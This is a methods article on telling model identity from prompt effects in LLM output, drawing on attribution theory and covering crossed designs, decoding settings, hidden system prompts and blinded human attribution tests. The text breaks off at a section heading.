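# Testing whether consistent AI output comes from the model or from the prompt

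## Why consistency alone does not show its cause

A large language model's output depends on both its training and its prompt. So when a model keeps answering in the same way, or when two models answer alike, the cause may be the training or the prompt. A pattern that comes from training will persist in other uses of the model, whereas rewriting the prompt should remove a pattern that the prompt produced.

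Suppose a tester asks model A ten times how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. Each time, the model opens with an apology, declines in one sentence, and closes by offering to talk about trust in the relationship. The tester then gives the same prompt ten times to model B, from another company, and gets the same moves in nearly the same words. Model A's consistency alone therefore doesn't show that the pattern is specific to model A. The twenty matching replies have at least three possible explanations.

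### Three explanations and what each predicts

*Model identity* means the stable tendencies that show in a model's output and distinguish it from other models, such as how long its sentences run or how readily it refuses. On this account, A's replies are alike because A has a stable way of declining, and B's replies resemble A's only by coincidence, because B has a similar but separate tendency.

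The *situation* is everything the model is given: the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the user's prompt, any role the model has to play, and the earlier text of the conversation. Here the request itself makes the output consistent, because there are few ways to decline it politely and any competent model would use one of them. A *constraining prompt* is a prompt that few different outputs would satisfy.

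*Shared training* covers tendencies that several models have in common because their data and training methods overlap. If both companies trained on similar text and rewarded similar refusals, A and B would agree without the prompt forcing them to, and their behavior would not be specific to either model.

To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to change something and check whether the pattern persists. If the new prompt asks for a soup recipe, the refusal can't carry over, so the tester needs to track a feature that could appear in any reply, such as the closing offer of further help.

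| If the cause is | Another model, same prompt | Same model, unrelated prompt | Another model, unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| model identity | the feature goes | the feature stays | the feature goes |
| the situation | the feature stays | the feature goes | the feature goes |
| shared training | the feature stays, if the other model had similar training | the feature stays | the feature stays, on the same condition |

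Swapping only the model cannot show whether a feature comes from the situation or from training the models share, because the feature would survive in both cases. Swapping only the prompt also leaves the source unclear, since a feature that survives may belong to this model or to a whole family of models. The table also describes cases with a single cause, but real output will usually have a mix of causes.

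It is also hard to decide what counts as a different prompt. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) put value-laden questions to three language models and varied the user's psychological profile across six types. The models gave nearly the same answers for every profile. A tester who varied only the profile might attribute that consistency to the models, but the questions could equally explain it.

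The opposite mistake is to treat a change as trivial when it isn't. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, morally irrelevant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, unpleasant anecdotes lowered the average probability of choosing the rule-following action by more than 30% in scenarios where the right choice was clear. GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift on two of the three benchmarks. These are small or older models, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Still, irrelevant text in the conversation is part of the situation, and it can change one model's choices without significantly changing another's.

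Model identity in this sense is also separate from the name a model gives for itself. That name can come from the system prompt, since a model will usually answer to a name the developer writes there. So can a persona, which *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes as a written profile that a language model is instructed to act out. A model can also pick up a name in training, including another company's name if its training text contained enough of that company's output. In any of these cases the name could change while the model's habits of phrasing stayed the same, so asking a model who it is tells a tester little about whether its writing is recognisable.

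### Kelley's covariation account

Social psychologists have long studied the same problem in people. In Gilbert and Malone's example, a basketball player misses a shot, either because he is a poor shooter or because the lighting was bad. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that people settle such questions by *covariation*, crediting an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. He later brought together his work on the subject in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973).

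*A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) describes in detail the three kinds of information that Kelley's account uses. These apply to language models if we treat the model as the person, the prompt as the stimulus, and each repeated run as an occasion.

- *Consensus* is how far others respond to the same stimulus in the same way. For models: does B answer this prompt as A does?
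- *Distinctiveness* is how far the person's response to this stimulus differs from their response to other stimuli. Does A answer other prompts differently?
- *Consistency* is how far the person responds to the same stimulus in the same way on other occasions. Does A give this answer every time?

Kelley predicted that people would attribute a behavior to the person when consensus and distinctiveness are low and consistency is high. In that case, only this person does it, and they do it every time and in response to everything. When all three are high, people should attribute the behavior to the stimulus, because everyone reliably does it in response to this stimulus and no other. When consensus and consistency are low and distinctiveness is high, people should attribute it to the circumstances of the moment.

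Consistency helps rule out a passing accident, but it can't show whether the person or the stimulus is the cause, because it is high in the patterns for both. Running the private-messages prompt a thousand times on model A would give a very precise estimate of A's behaviour on that prompt, but it wouldn't show whether the behaviour comes from A or from the prompt. To find out, the tester needs to measure consensus by running the prompt on other models, and distinctiveness by running other prompts on A.

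People don't weigh the evidence this way by default. In a 1972 experiment by McArthur, which Cheng and Novick review, consistency accounted for 20% of the variance in the causes people chose, distinctiveness for 10% and consensus for 3%. It seems fair to worry, though not to assume, that readers of model output behave similarly. If they do, repetition will impress them most, and learning that another model does the same thing will impress them least.

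When consensus is high, distinctiveness is low and consistency is high, everybody responds the same way to everything, all the time. Strictly, nothing covaries with the effect, and a model of attribution by Jaspars and colleagues identifies no cause. Yet 45% of McArthur's subjects attributed the effect to the person, as did 43% in a later study by Orvis and colleagues and 23% in one by Jaspars.

Van Overwalle and Heylighen, in *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance*, argue that the pattern is more informative than that. They use John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for whatever stays constant across all the cases in which the effect occurs. In their example, a student, John, fails an exam. If every student failed, the cause lies outside John; if John has always failed it before, the cause is stable; if he fails all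 his other courses too, the cause is general. Shared training fits the description of an external, stable and general cause, since it lies outside any single model and doesn't depend on the prompt. Their experiments concerned people judging people, so the extension to language models is an analogy, but it suggests looking at shared training when every model in a study shows the same habit on every prompt.

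### The missing comparison

Cheng and Novick explain differently why some subjects blamed the person. They picture the possible evidence as a cube of persons, stimuli and occasions. Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency each cover only a strip running out from the event, which leaves out most of the cube, including how other people respond to other stimuli. Subjects may have filled that gap with assumptions and then reasoned sensibly from them. To test this, Cheng and Novick gave 91 students 15 problems that specified every region of the cube. They concluded that the inference process was unbiased when people had complete information.

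Their model replaces Kelley's loose comparison to statistics with a simple calculation. A factor counts as a cause if the effect is noticeably more common with the factor than without it:

contrast = P(effect | factor present) − P(effect | factor absent)

For a combination of factors, such as this model with this prompt, the relevant quantity is the difference between two such differences. The following invented figures give the share of replies that end with an offer of further help.

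| | Private-messages prompt | Short-story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% |
| Model B | 95% | 10% |

On the private-messages prompt alone, A and B make the offer equally often, so testing only that prompt would suggest that they have the same habit. Averaged over both prompts, A makes the offer 82.5% of the time and B 52.5%, a contrast of 30 percentage points. The prompts differ by more: averaged over both models, the rate is 95% on the private-messages prompt and 40% on the other, a contrast of 55 points. The combined effect, which is how much the gap between the models changes from one prompt to the other, is 60 points. These results suggest that A tends to make this offer almost anywhere, while B makes it mostly when refusing.

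That conclusion depends mostly on the bottom right cell. Without it, the tester would know that B matches A on the first prompt (high consensus) and that A behaves fairly similarly on both prompts (fairly low distinctiveness), which is close to the ambiguous pattern that misled McArthur's subjects. If B had also scored 70% on the story, that would have been evidence for a cause the two models have in common. This is why it helps to use a *crossed design*, in which every model answers every prompt several times.

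### Strong and weak situations

The figures in the left-hand column are identical even though the models differ. Personality psychology calls situations that produce this kind of uniformity *strong*. *How Do Men and Women Perceive a High-Stakes Test Situation?* recounts that the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1977 that situations are "most likely to exert powerful effects" when they give clear incentives and clear expectations about how to behave. *Weak* situations lack such cues and leave more to the individual.

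*Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with traffic lights. A red light is a strong situation because drivers know they have to stop. At a yellow light, some stop and others speed up. A set of online notes titled *the strong situation hypothesis cooper e withey, 2009* attributes to Mischel an example of a weak situation, the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up a story about a picture and the story depends more on the teller than on the picture. For an AI model, a request that calls for a polite refusal looks a lot like the red light, while the prompt "Write a story about this photograph" sets nearly the same task as the Thematic Apperception Test.

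Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, explain why strong situations separate people so badly. They compare situations to exam questions. A question that everyone gets right reveals nothing about who is the better student, and neither does one that everyone gets wrong. The Rasch model, a standard tool in the theory of testing, expresses this as

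P = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − d))

where P is the probability of the behaviour, t is the person's tendency towards it, and d is how hard the situation makes it. Take two models whose tendencies to refuse are 0 and 1. On a borderline request with d = 0.5 they refuse 38% and 62% of the time, which is easy to notice. On a request that all but demands refusal, with d = −5, the rates are 99.3% and 99.8%. The underlying difference hasn't changed at all, but ten replies from each model would come out as twenty refusals about nine times in ten.

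Schmitt and colleagues add the opposite case, the *strong person*, whose trait is so extreme that situations barely affect it. A model that refused almost everything would be an example.

Researchers dispute how well the theory holds up in people. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, traced the "conventional wisdom" that personality matters least in strong situations and found a gap between the claim and the evidence. Schmitt and colleagues also cite three studies by Marshall and Brown in which people with aggressive dispositions reported significantly more anger than others even under strong provocation, where the theory predicts almost no difference.

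Research on work gives the hypothesis more support. Alaybek and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness predicted job performance less well in tightly prescribed occupations, such as nuclear equipment technician, than in loosely prescribed ones, such as poet. A second meta-analysis found the same for all five major personality traits. Occupations also differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it makes the hypothesis hard to dismiss outright. It suggests that tight prescription weakens personality's influence, though that influence may still be detectable. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a constraining prompt has either erased the differences between models or left them intact, and needs to measure its effect on the models themselves.

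### Terms for measuring likeness

"Nearly the same words" is too vague to measure, so a common approach is to compare *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder (itself a kind of language model) assigns to a text, so that similar texts get nearby points. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

*Cosine distance* measures how far two embeddings point in different directions, from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones. To calculate it, we multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, divide the sum by the lengths of both lists, and subtract the result from 1. If A's refusal has the embedding (3, 4), B's refusal (4, 3) and a poem (4, −3), each has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². For the two refusals, the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and 24/25 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. For A's refusal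 and the poem, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so their distance is 1. A small distance between the refusals confirms that they are alike, but it doesn't show why.

Another approach is to ask human or automated judges which model wrote each text. Their scores mean little unless compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy that guessing would give. This is 50% for two equally likely sources and 25% for four. If model A wrote 70% of the texts, a judge could score 70% by always answering "A".

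A *null result* is a test result that shows no difference. There may be no difference, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. For example, suppose a judge can correctly identify which of two models wrote a text 60% of the time. If she sees 20 texts, half from each model, she needs 15 correct answers to rule out guessing by the usual 5% standard, and she will get that many only about one time in eight. If all 20 texts are refusals of the same request, her accuracy may be even lower, and she would likely score near 50% even for two models whose short stories she could easily tell apart.

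## Setting up the comparison: prompts, samples and controls

A poor choice of texts can hide a real difference between two models, as when a judge sees only refusals, or suggest a difference that doesn't exist. So before comparing outputs, the tester needs to decide which prompts to send, how often to send them, what settings to use, and which outputs to leave out.

The running example from here on is an invented study that tests whether models A and B, from two different companies, write in recognisably different ways. Half of the 40 prompts are constraining, such as "In one sentence, tell a customer that we can't refund an opened product." The other half are open, such as "Write 200 words on anything you like." Each model answers every prompt ten times, which gives 800 texts.

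| | 20 constraining prompts | 20 open prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 texts | 200 texts |
| Model B | 200 texts | 200 texts |

### Every model, every prompt, several times

The design is crossed, meaning both models answer all 40 prompts. If A had written the refund refusals and B the open texts, any difference between their outputs could come from the prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used a larger crossed design in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, with 12 models answering 10 prompts 100 times each. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. The invented study has only two models, so it can't separate model identity from shared training. Doing so would require more models answering the same prompts.

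The repeats matter because a model picks its words partly by chance, so a single output (a *draw*) may not be typical. In the earlier invented figures, A ended 70% of its short stories with an offer of further help and B only 10%. If we compared one story from each, the two would match 34% of the time, and 3% of the time only B's would have the offer.

In the plastic-bottle data, differences among a model's answers to the same prompt made up 11% of the variance in originality scores and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. A study that samples only one answer per prompt can't measure this variation separately, so it will count it as an effect of the prompts or the models. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much rewording changes models' results, used one run for each wording of each item, so it gives its estimate of the prompt effect only as an upper bound.

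The number of draws needed depends on what the tester wants to detect. A phrase that appears in one answer out of ten will be missing from a set of ten draws 35% of the time, but from a set of fifty less than 1% of the time. Haase and colleagues found that average originality settled fairly quickly, but that capturing the full spread of outputs and the rare exceptional ones took 50 draws or more. Ten draws per prompt should therefore be enough for averages over 20 prompts, but not for detecting rare patterns on a single prompt.

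With a fixed budget, the tester also has to choose between more draws per prompt and more prompts. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises. The method offers the model several equivalent tools, such as four calendar functions with different names, and records which one it calls. With 20 prompts and 5 draws per prompt, the test distinguished 66% of 630 pairs of different models. Doubling the draws raised this to 94%, while tripling the prompts raised it to 69%.

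Those were choices from a short list, and prose may behave differently. The test also showed only whether two models differ on the prompts it used. For a claim that A and B differ on open prompts in general, the sample size is 20, the number of prompts, no matter how often each one is run. Psychologists call the error of treating a sample of items as if it were the whole population the *fixed-effect fallacy*, and Haase and colleagues see a similar error in studies that treat one output as representative of everything a model would write.

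### Matching the decoding settings

*Decoding settings* control the randomness of the output. The main one is *temperature*. Near 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. If A runs at 0.2 and B at 1.0, B's texts will probably vary more, and the tester could mistake the effect of the setting for a trait of B. The obvious remedy is to give both models the same value.

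Haase and colleagues argue against giving every model the same temperature, because the same value affects different models differently and so creates a "false equivalence". They kept each provider's defaults, which are also what most users get. They acknowledge that their "model" factor therefore combines the trained model with its default settings and the provider's own system prompts. Defaults seem better for a claim about products as people use them. For a claim about the trained models themselves, the tester should match the settings and ideally repeat part of the study at a second temperature.

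For many current models the tester doesn't have the choice. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 of 205 models ignored the temperature setting, and several rejected the seed, a number that is supposed to make random choices repeatable. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that no longer have any effect on that model, and OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. (OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.)

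A temperature setting can also fail without an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call. OpenAI's own interface returns an error when a request sets the temperature for one of its reasoning models. Through OpenRouter, the same request succeeded but the model ran at its internal default, so the tester's log would show a temperature of 0 that was never applied. According to *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), OpenRouter fills in 1.0 when the setting is left out, so omitting it doesn't guarantee the maker's default either.

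*Failing to Explore* (2026) offers a workable compromise. It used a temperature of 0.7 where a model allowed it and the provider's default otherwise, and kept the other settings identical where possible. The difference in temperature between models may not always matter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended temperatures in any of eleven models. But its items offered a choice between two answers, and 200 words of free text leave far more room for random variation.

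### Grading the prompts

The running example uses only the two ends of the scale, which makes the contrast clear but can't show where between them the models start to differ. A fuller study would add intermediate prompts, such as one that asks for a 100-word refund email but leaves the tone open.

To grade how constraining a prompt is, the tester can estimate how many clearly different answers would satisfy it. That estimate is worth checking against pilot outputs, which can come from a third model not otherwise used in the study, but not from A or B. If the tester called a prompt constraining because A and B answered it alike, the finding that models agree on constraining prompts would be true by definition.

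The pilot is worth running because a prompt's wording doesn't reliably show how much it will constrain the output. One of the plastic-bottle prompts added a small formatting rule against titles and colons. The models followed it in 99.99% of their ideas, and in doing so converged on the same phrasings. Common ideas appeared as exact duplicates more than 100 times, and the share of unique ideas was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the plain prompt. Another prompt had a longer addition, a statement that the model was the most creative person on the planet, but it had the opposite effect. The variance in originality between models rose from 0.037 to 0.112.

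### Rewording each prompt

A result that depends on one particular wording is weak evidence, so the tester should also write paraphrases. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the sources of variation by calculating one standard deviation from ten runs of the same wording, another from 30 wordings at temperature 0, and a third from the models' average answers. The tester can then see whether answers vary more between models than between wordings.

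Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) best show how much one model's answers can vary under small changes, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They tested 29 models (the abstract counts 25) on two personality questionnaires with 71 statements in all, which the models rated from 1 to 5. In the main experiments, they ran the questionnaires in 250 random orders at temperature 0, presenting one statement at a time and leaving the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so that only the text before each statement changed.

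Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The team also wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement. Paraphrasing made answers significantly more variable than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller models. Letting models reason before answering generally increased variability too, but the team ran that comparison at temperature 0.6, so some of the variability came from chance as well as order.

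Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from self-ratings, which are quite different from actual writing. The gap between the models also matters. A shift of 0.3 won't hide the difference between models that average 4.5 and 2.5 on a statement, but if they average 4.1 and 4.0, a single ordering could easily rank them the wrong way round.

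The plastic-bottle study found less sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Originality stayed about the same as with the plain prompt when the prompt used synonyms, reordered the information or contained typing errors. This may be because an average over a long list of ideas varies less than a single rating, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

This suggests two precautions for the running example. The tester sends every prompt in a fresh conversation, because question order had an effect only when earlier turns stayed in the context. The tester also has five prompts of each kind reworded and collects ten answers from each model to each new wording, which adds 200 texts separate from the main 800. A person or a third model should do the rewording, because prompts written by A might carry A's phrasing into B's answers.

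### Comparing a model with itself

Two sets of text will differ somewhat on any measure, even if one model wrote both, so the tester needs to know how large that difference is. In the running example, the simplest way to find out is to split A's ten answers to each prompt into two sets of five and run the whole analysis as if they came from two models. If these two sets differ about as much as A differs from B, the study has found no evidence of a difference between the models.

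Wang and colleagues ran this control on 36 models, comparing each model with itself using three tests. They found no differences with their own test or an older text-based one. The third test produced false alarms for 2 models (5.6%), about the rate expected at a 5% significance level. A much higher rate would have pointed to a fault in the procedure.

But splitting one batch can't reveal changes on the provider's side, because all ten answers may come from the same afternoon and the same version of the service. A second batch from A a week later would be a better control if the budget allows it.

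### Fixing hypotheses and exclusions in advance

A tester can compare texts on many features, and some will differ by chance. If a tester checks 20 unrelated features at the 5% standard and the models don't differ on any of them, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. So the tester should write down the main hypothesis before collecting the texts. In the running example, the hypothesis could be that A and B are easier to tell apart on open prompts than on constraining ones. Anything the tester notices later can go into a new study.

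Exclusions need the same treatment, and refusals are the hardest case. Suppose A declines three of ten requests for a story on a sensitive subject and B declines none. If the tester discards A's refusals, the comparison misses a real difference between the models. If the tester keeps them, people may identify A by its refusals alone and learn nothing about its stories. Asking A again until it complies is worse still, because the refusal rate is then not recorded. It's probably best to keep and label every refusal, and to report results with and without them.

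Existing studies handle unusable answers differently. Tosato and colleagues discarded any run that contained an invalid answer, which removed at most 0.35% of runs. Wang and colleagues counted missing and malformed tool calls as separate outcomes. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* treats a model's run-to-run variation as undefined when there are fewer than two valid answers, because a zero would make constant refusal look like perfect stability. Each rule is defensible, but a tester who chooses one after seeing the results can pick the one that favours the hypothesis.

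### Names, formatting and length

Some texts contain clues to their source that have little to do with how the model writes, most obviously a model's name. The name may also be wrong. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, found that more than a third named a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. A judge who trusted that name would credit the text to Anthropic. The tester should therefore replace the names of all models and AI companies, not only those of A and B, with a neutral placeholder.

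Headings, bullet points and bold type are nearly as easy to spot. These habits are part of a model's identity, but the near-perfect compliance with the no-colons rule suggests they are shallow. The tester can prepare two versions of each text, the original and one in plain paragraphs. If people can tell A from B only in the originals, they are relying on the formatting.

Length raises a similar problem and also affects embeddings. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 listed more than 150 uses for a plastic bottle on average, while Gemini 3 Pro listed about 14. Haase and colleagues also found that longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores, so they adjusted the scores for length and ranked the models again. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the longest ideas, stayed first.

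In the running example, the constraining prompts ask for a sentence and the open ones ask for 200 words. If judges do worse on the refund refusals, that may be because they had less to read. To check, the tester can also show judges only the first sentence of each open text. If A and B are still easier to tell apart from those sentences than from the refusals, length alone can't explain the difference.

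### System prompts that providers add

A model's provider may add a system prompt that the tester never sees. If A's provider does this and B's doesn't, the tester will mistake the effect of the hidden prompt for a difference between the models. If one provider adds the same text to both, the models may look more alike than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which collected 50 responses per prompt from 38 models under one decoding policy, therefore counts the interface among the sources of the variation it measured.

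Hidden text adds to the number of *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads) that a provider reports and bills for each prompt. For open models, the tester can calculate the expected number and compare the two. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 models on OpenRouter. For 44% of them, the reported count differed from the count expected under the official format. Not all of those had hidden prompts, since some counts were too low or changed from call to call, but nine showed a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens.

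Even a tiny addition to the prompt can affect the results. Wang and colleagues changed only the system message for five small open models, then ran four tests of whether each model was still the same. Every "no" was a false alarm, because the models themselves had not changed.

| What the test compares | A single space | "You are a helpful assistant." | A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens |
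|---|---|---|---|
| text, character by character | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| how likely a trusted copy finds each word | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| embeddings of the responses | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| choice of tool | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The models had fewer than two billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Wang and colleagues also designed the test in the last row. Still, the results suggest that the more a test relies on exact wording, the more a hidden prompt can skew its result.

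Studies of self-identification have to screen for hidden prompts, because these can supply the name a model gives. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* excluded 25 models, including Grok 4 and MiniMax M1, because every provider offering them on OpenRouter showed unexpected token counts. A larger, similar study began with 238 models and sent each provider the message "hi", which should take no more than about ten tokens with standard formatting. It kept the 180 models for which at least one provider passed this check, added ten self-hosted models, and blocked OpenRouter from switching providers partway through.

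The same model can behave differently through two providers even when both pass the token-count check. In the larger sweep, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own, although both had passed. Providers may also run a compressed copy of a model. When Wang and colleagues compared two open models with copies stored at 4-bit precision, both text-based tests classified the copy as a different model each time. In the running example, the tester gets each model directly from the company that made it, sends no system prompt to either, and records the token count of every call.

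## Running and scoring a blinded attribution test with human judges

In a *blinded attribution* test, judges who can't see the source of a text say which model wrote it. If they do better than guessing, the models must differ on those prompts in a way people can notice. If they don't, the result is null, but the judges may have missed a real difference. Good preparation makes that less likely, and the right statistics show how large the missed difference could be.

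In the running example, models A and B have each answered 40 prompts ten times. The tester pairs every answer from A with an answer from B to the same prompt, which gives 200 pairs from the constraining prompts and 200 from the open ones. Twenty judges each see ten pairs of each kind, all from different prompts, and pick the text in each pair that A wrote.

### What each task asks of a judge

The tester could have set the task in several other ways, and they demand different things of the judge.

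- *Name the source.* The judge reads one text and names the model, so she has to know how each candidate writes. Without a list of candidates this is extremely hard even for language models. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for 22.6% of texts and the exact model for 0.1%.
- *Pick A's text from a pair.* The judge still has to know A's style, but she can compare the two texts directly. Both answer the same prompt, so the topic gives nothing away.
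- *Same or different.* The judge reads two texts and decides whether one model wrote both. She needn't know either model, but she has to decide how much two texts by one author can differ.
- *Odd one out.* The judge reads three texts, two of them from the same model, and picks the third. This doesn't require knowing the models either, and the chance level is one in three.

The same judge, with the same eye for the difference, will score quite differently in these formats. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people can perceive from how they choose to answer, makes it possible to estimate by how much. It assumes that each text gives the judge an impression of how much it resembles A's writing. The impressions from A's texts and B's texts form two overlapping bell curves, and *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. For pairs,

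accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. An accuracy of 66% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of 0.58. The table shows what the same d′ would produce in the other formats, for a judge with no bias towards any answer. The last column gives the number of independent judgments needed for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% standard.

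| Task | Chance level | Expected accuracy | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick A's text from a pair | 50% | 66% | 75 |
| Read one text and say A or B | 50% | 61% | 147 |
| Same or different | 50% | 53% | about 2,800 |
| Odd one out of three | 33% | 36% | about 1,900 |

So a score of 53% on a same-or-different test doesn't contradict a score of 66% on a pair test, but the same-or-different test needs nearly forty times as many judgments. Real judges won't follow the theory exactly, but some evidence supports the advantage of pairs. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people were more accurate when human and AI texts were presented in pairs than when they were presented singly.

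Pairs seem best when the tester can teach the judges what A and B sound like. The odd-one-out task makes more sense when there are no labelled texts to teach with, or when the tester only wants to know whether people notice any difference.

### Why judges need labelled examples

Suppose model A writes short sentences and model B writes long ones. A judge who has never read either model's writing may see the difference and still not know which text is A's. If she assumes throughout that A writes the long sentences, she'll get every pair wrong, while a judge who assumes the opposite will get every pair right. The average score over many such judges would be about 50%, the same as for random guessing, even though all of them could tell the texts apart.

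To catch this, the tester should look at each judge's score as well as the average. Judges who guess separately on each of 20 pairs will mostly score between about 30% and 70%. Judges who can see the difference but don't know which style is whose will mostly score near 0% or 100%.

A milder version of the problem appears in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where the judges were language models that matched three answers to three authors. GPT-4o averaged 0.76 correct matches per set, which isn't significantly below the average of 1 expected from guessing. But it got all three wrong in 24 of 42 sets, compared with about 14 expected from guessing.

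People make consistent errors too. Milička's team had 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and pick the human one. Accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 65.1% when participants were told after each pair whether they were right. Several people in the group without feedback were wrong most of the time, probably because they had a mistaken idea of how AI writes and nothing corrected it. That group also made the most errors when its members felt most sure, with accuracy below 50% at the highest level of confidence.

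In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to label articles as human or AI and to explain each answer in a paragraph. The four judges who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also 51.7% of the human ones. They mistakenly treated any fancy word or neutral prose as a sign of AI, and correct grammar as a sign of a human author. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not much below the 4.39 of the five experienced users, who caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

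Even experienced users can know one model's habits and not another's. One of the five judges caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles with no false alarms. The same judge had never used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and caught only 80% of its articles, with a false alarm rate of 30%. This judge relied more than the others on a list of typical AI words, and Claude overused different words. Unfamiliarity doesn't always hurt detection, since three other judges without Claude experience still caught at least 96.7% of its articles.

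These tests all compared human writing with AI writing, and telling two models apart takes more specific knowledge. A word like "testament" may suggest that an AI wrote the text, but it won't help a judge choose between models A and B if both overuse it.

The remedy is to show judges labelled examples first. Milička and colleagues review an earlier study that tried three kinds of brief training: written instructions about which cues to trust, annotated examples, and labelled pairs to compare. All three improved performance somewhat, but only the improvement from training with examples was significant.

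In the running example, the tester writes 20 extra prompts, half of them constraining, and collects a pair of answers to each, one from each model. Judges study ten pairs with the labels visible, then practise on the other ten, with feedback after each. The practice prompts must not appear in the test, because judges might remember what A wrote about a subject instead of learning its style.

The tester could also keep only the judges who do well in practice trials. This is legitimate if the cut-off uses practice scores alone and is set in advance, but it narrows the claim to judges like those selected. After Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge among their first five, they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Their results show what experienced users can do, but are weak evidence about readers in general.

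### Running the sessions

Clues to the source can remain in an answer's content even after the tester masks model names and flattens formatting. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), judges had to tell human answers about short social scenarios from answers by GPT-4 and GPT-5. The researchers used only answers that counted as correct, so that judges couldn't rely on mistakes. In a comparison of A and B, though, frequent mistakes may help distinguish one model from the other, so the tester should handle faulty answers the same way as refusals.

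In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) went further. They collected game-theory problems from professors and from GPT-5, then had another model rewrite them all in one voice so that judges would respond to the substance. That would be a mistake in the running example, because A's style is part of what the tester wants judges to recognise, and a rewrite would replace much of it with a third model's.

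The order of the pairs and the side on which A's text appears should both be random. The person running the session shouldn't know the answers either, since a glance or a pause can reveal them.

#### Base rates and answering habits

When judges see one text at a time, their scores depend on how many texts come from each source. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), experts marked therapy transcripts as human or AI. Two-thirds of the transcripts had an AI therapist. The experts were right 56% of the time, below the paper's chance level of 67%, which a judge would score by answering "AI" every time.

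But the experts said "AI" for about 56% of the transcripts, and guessing at that rate would be right 52% of the time (0.67 × 0.56 + 0.33 × 0.44). Their accuracy was therefore slightly above guessing rather than well below it, though they didn't label AI transcripts "AI" significantly more often than human ones. They also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

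Some judges rarely use one of the available labels. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could call a research abstract human-written, AI-generated, or human-written with AI edits. They chose "AI-generated" only about 10% of the time, and in only 3 of the 33 cases where an AI had generated the abstract. Judges who rarely use a label will miss most of the texts it fits, even if they can tell those texts apart from the others. This habit is visible in a full table of answers by true source but not in a single accuracy figure.

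The pair format avoids most of this. Every pair contains exactly one text by A, so a judge's tendency to answer "A" can't raise or lower the score. If the sides are randomized, a preference for the left-hand text doesn't affect the score on average either.

#### Feedback, fatigue and attention

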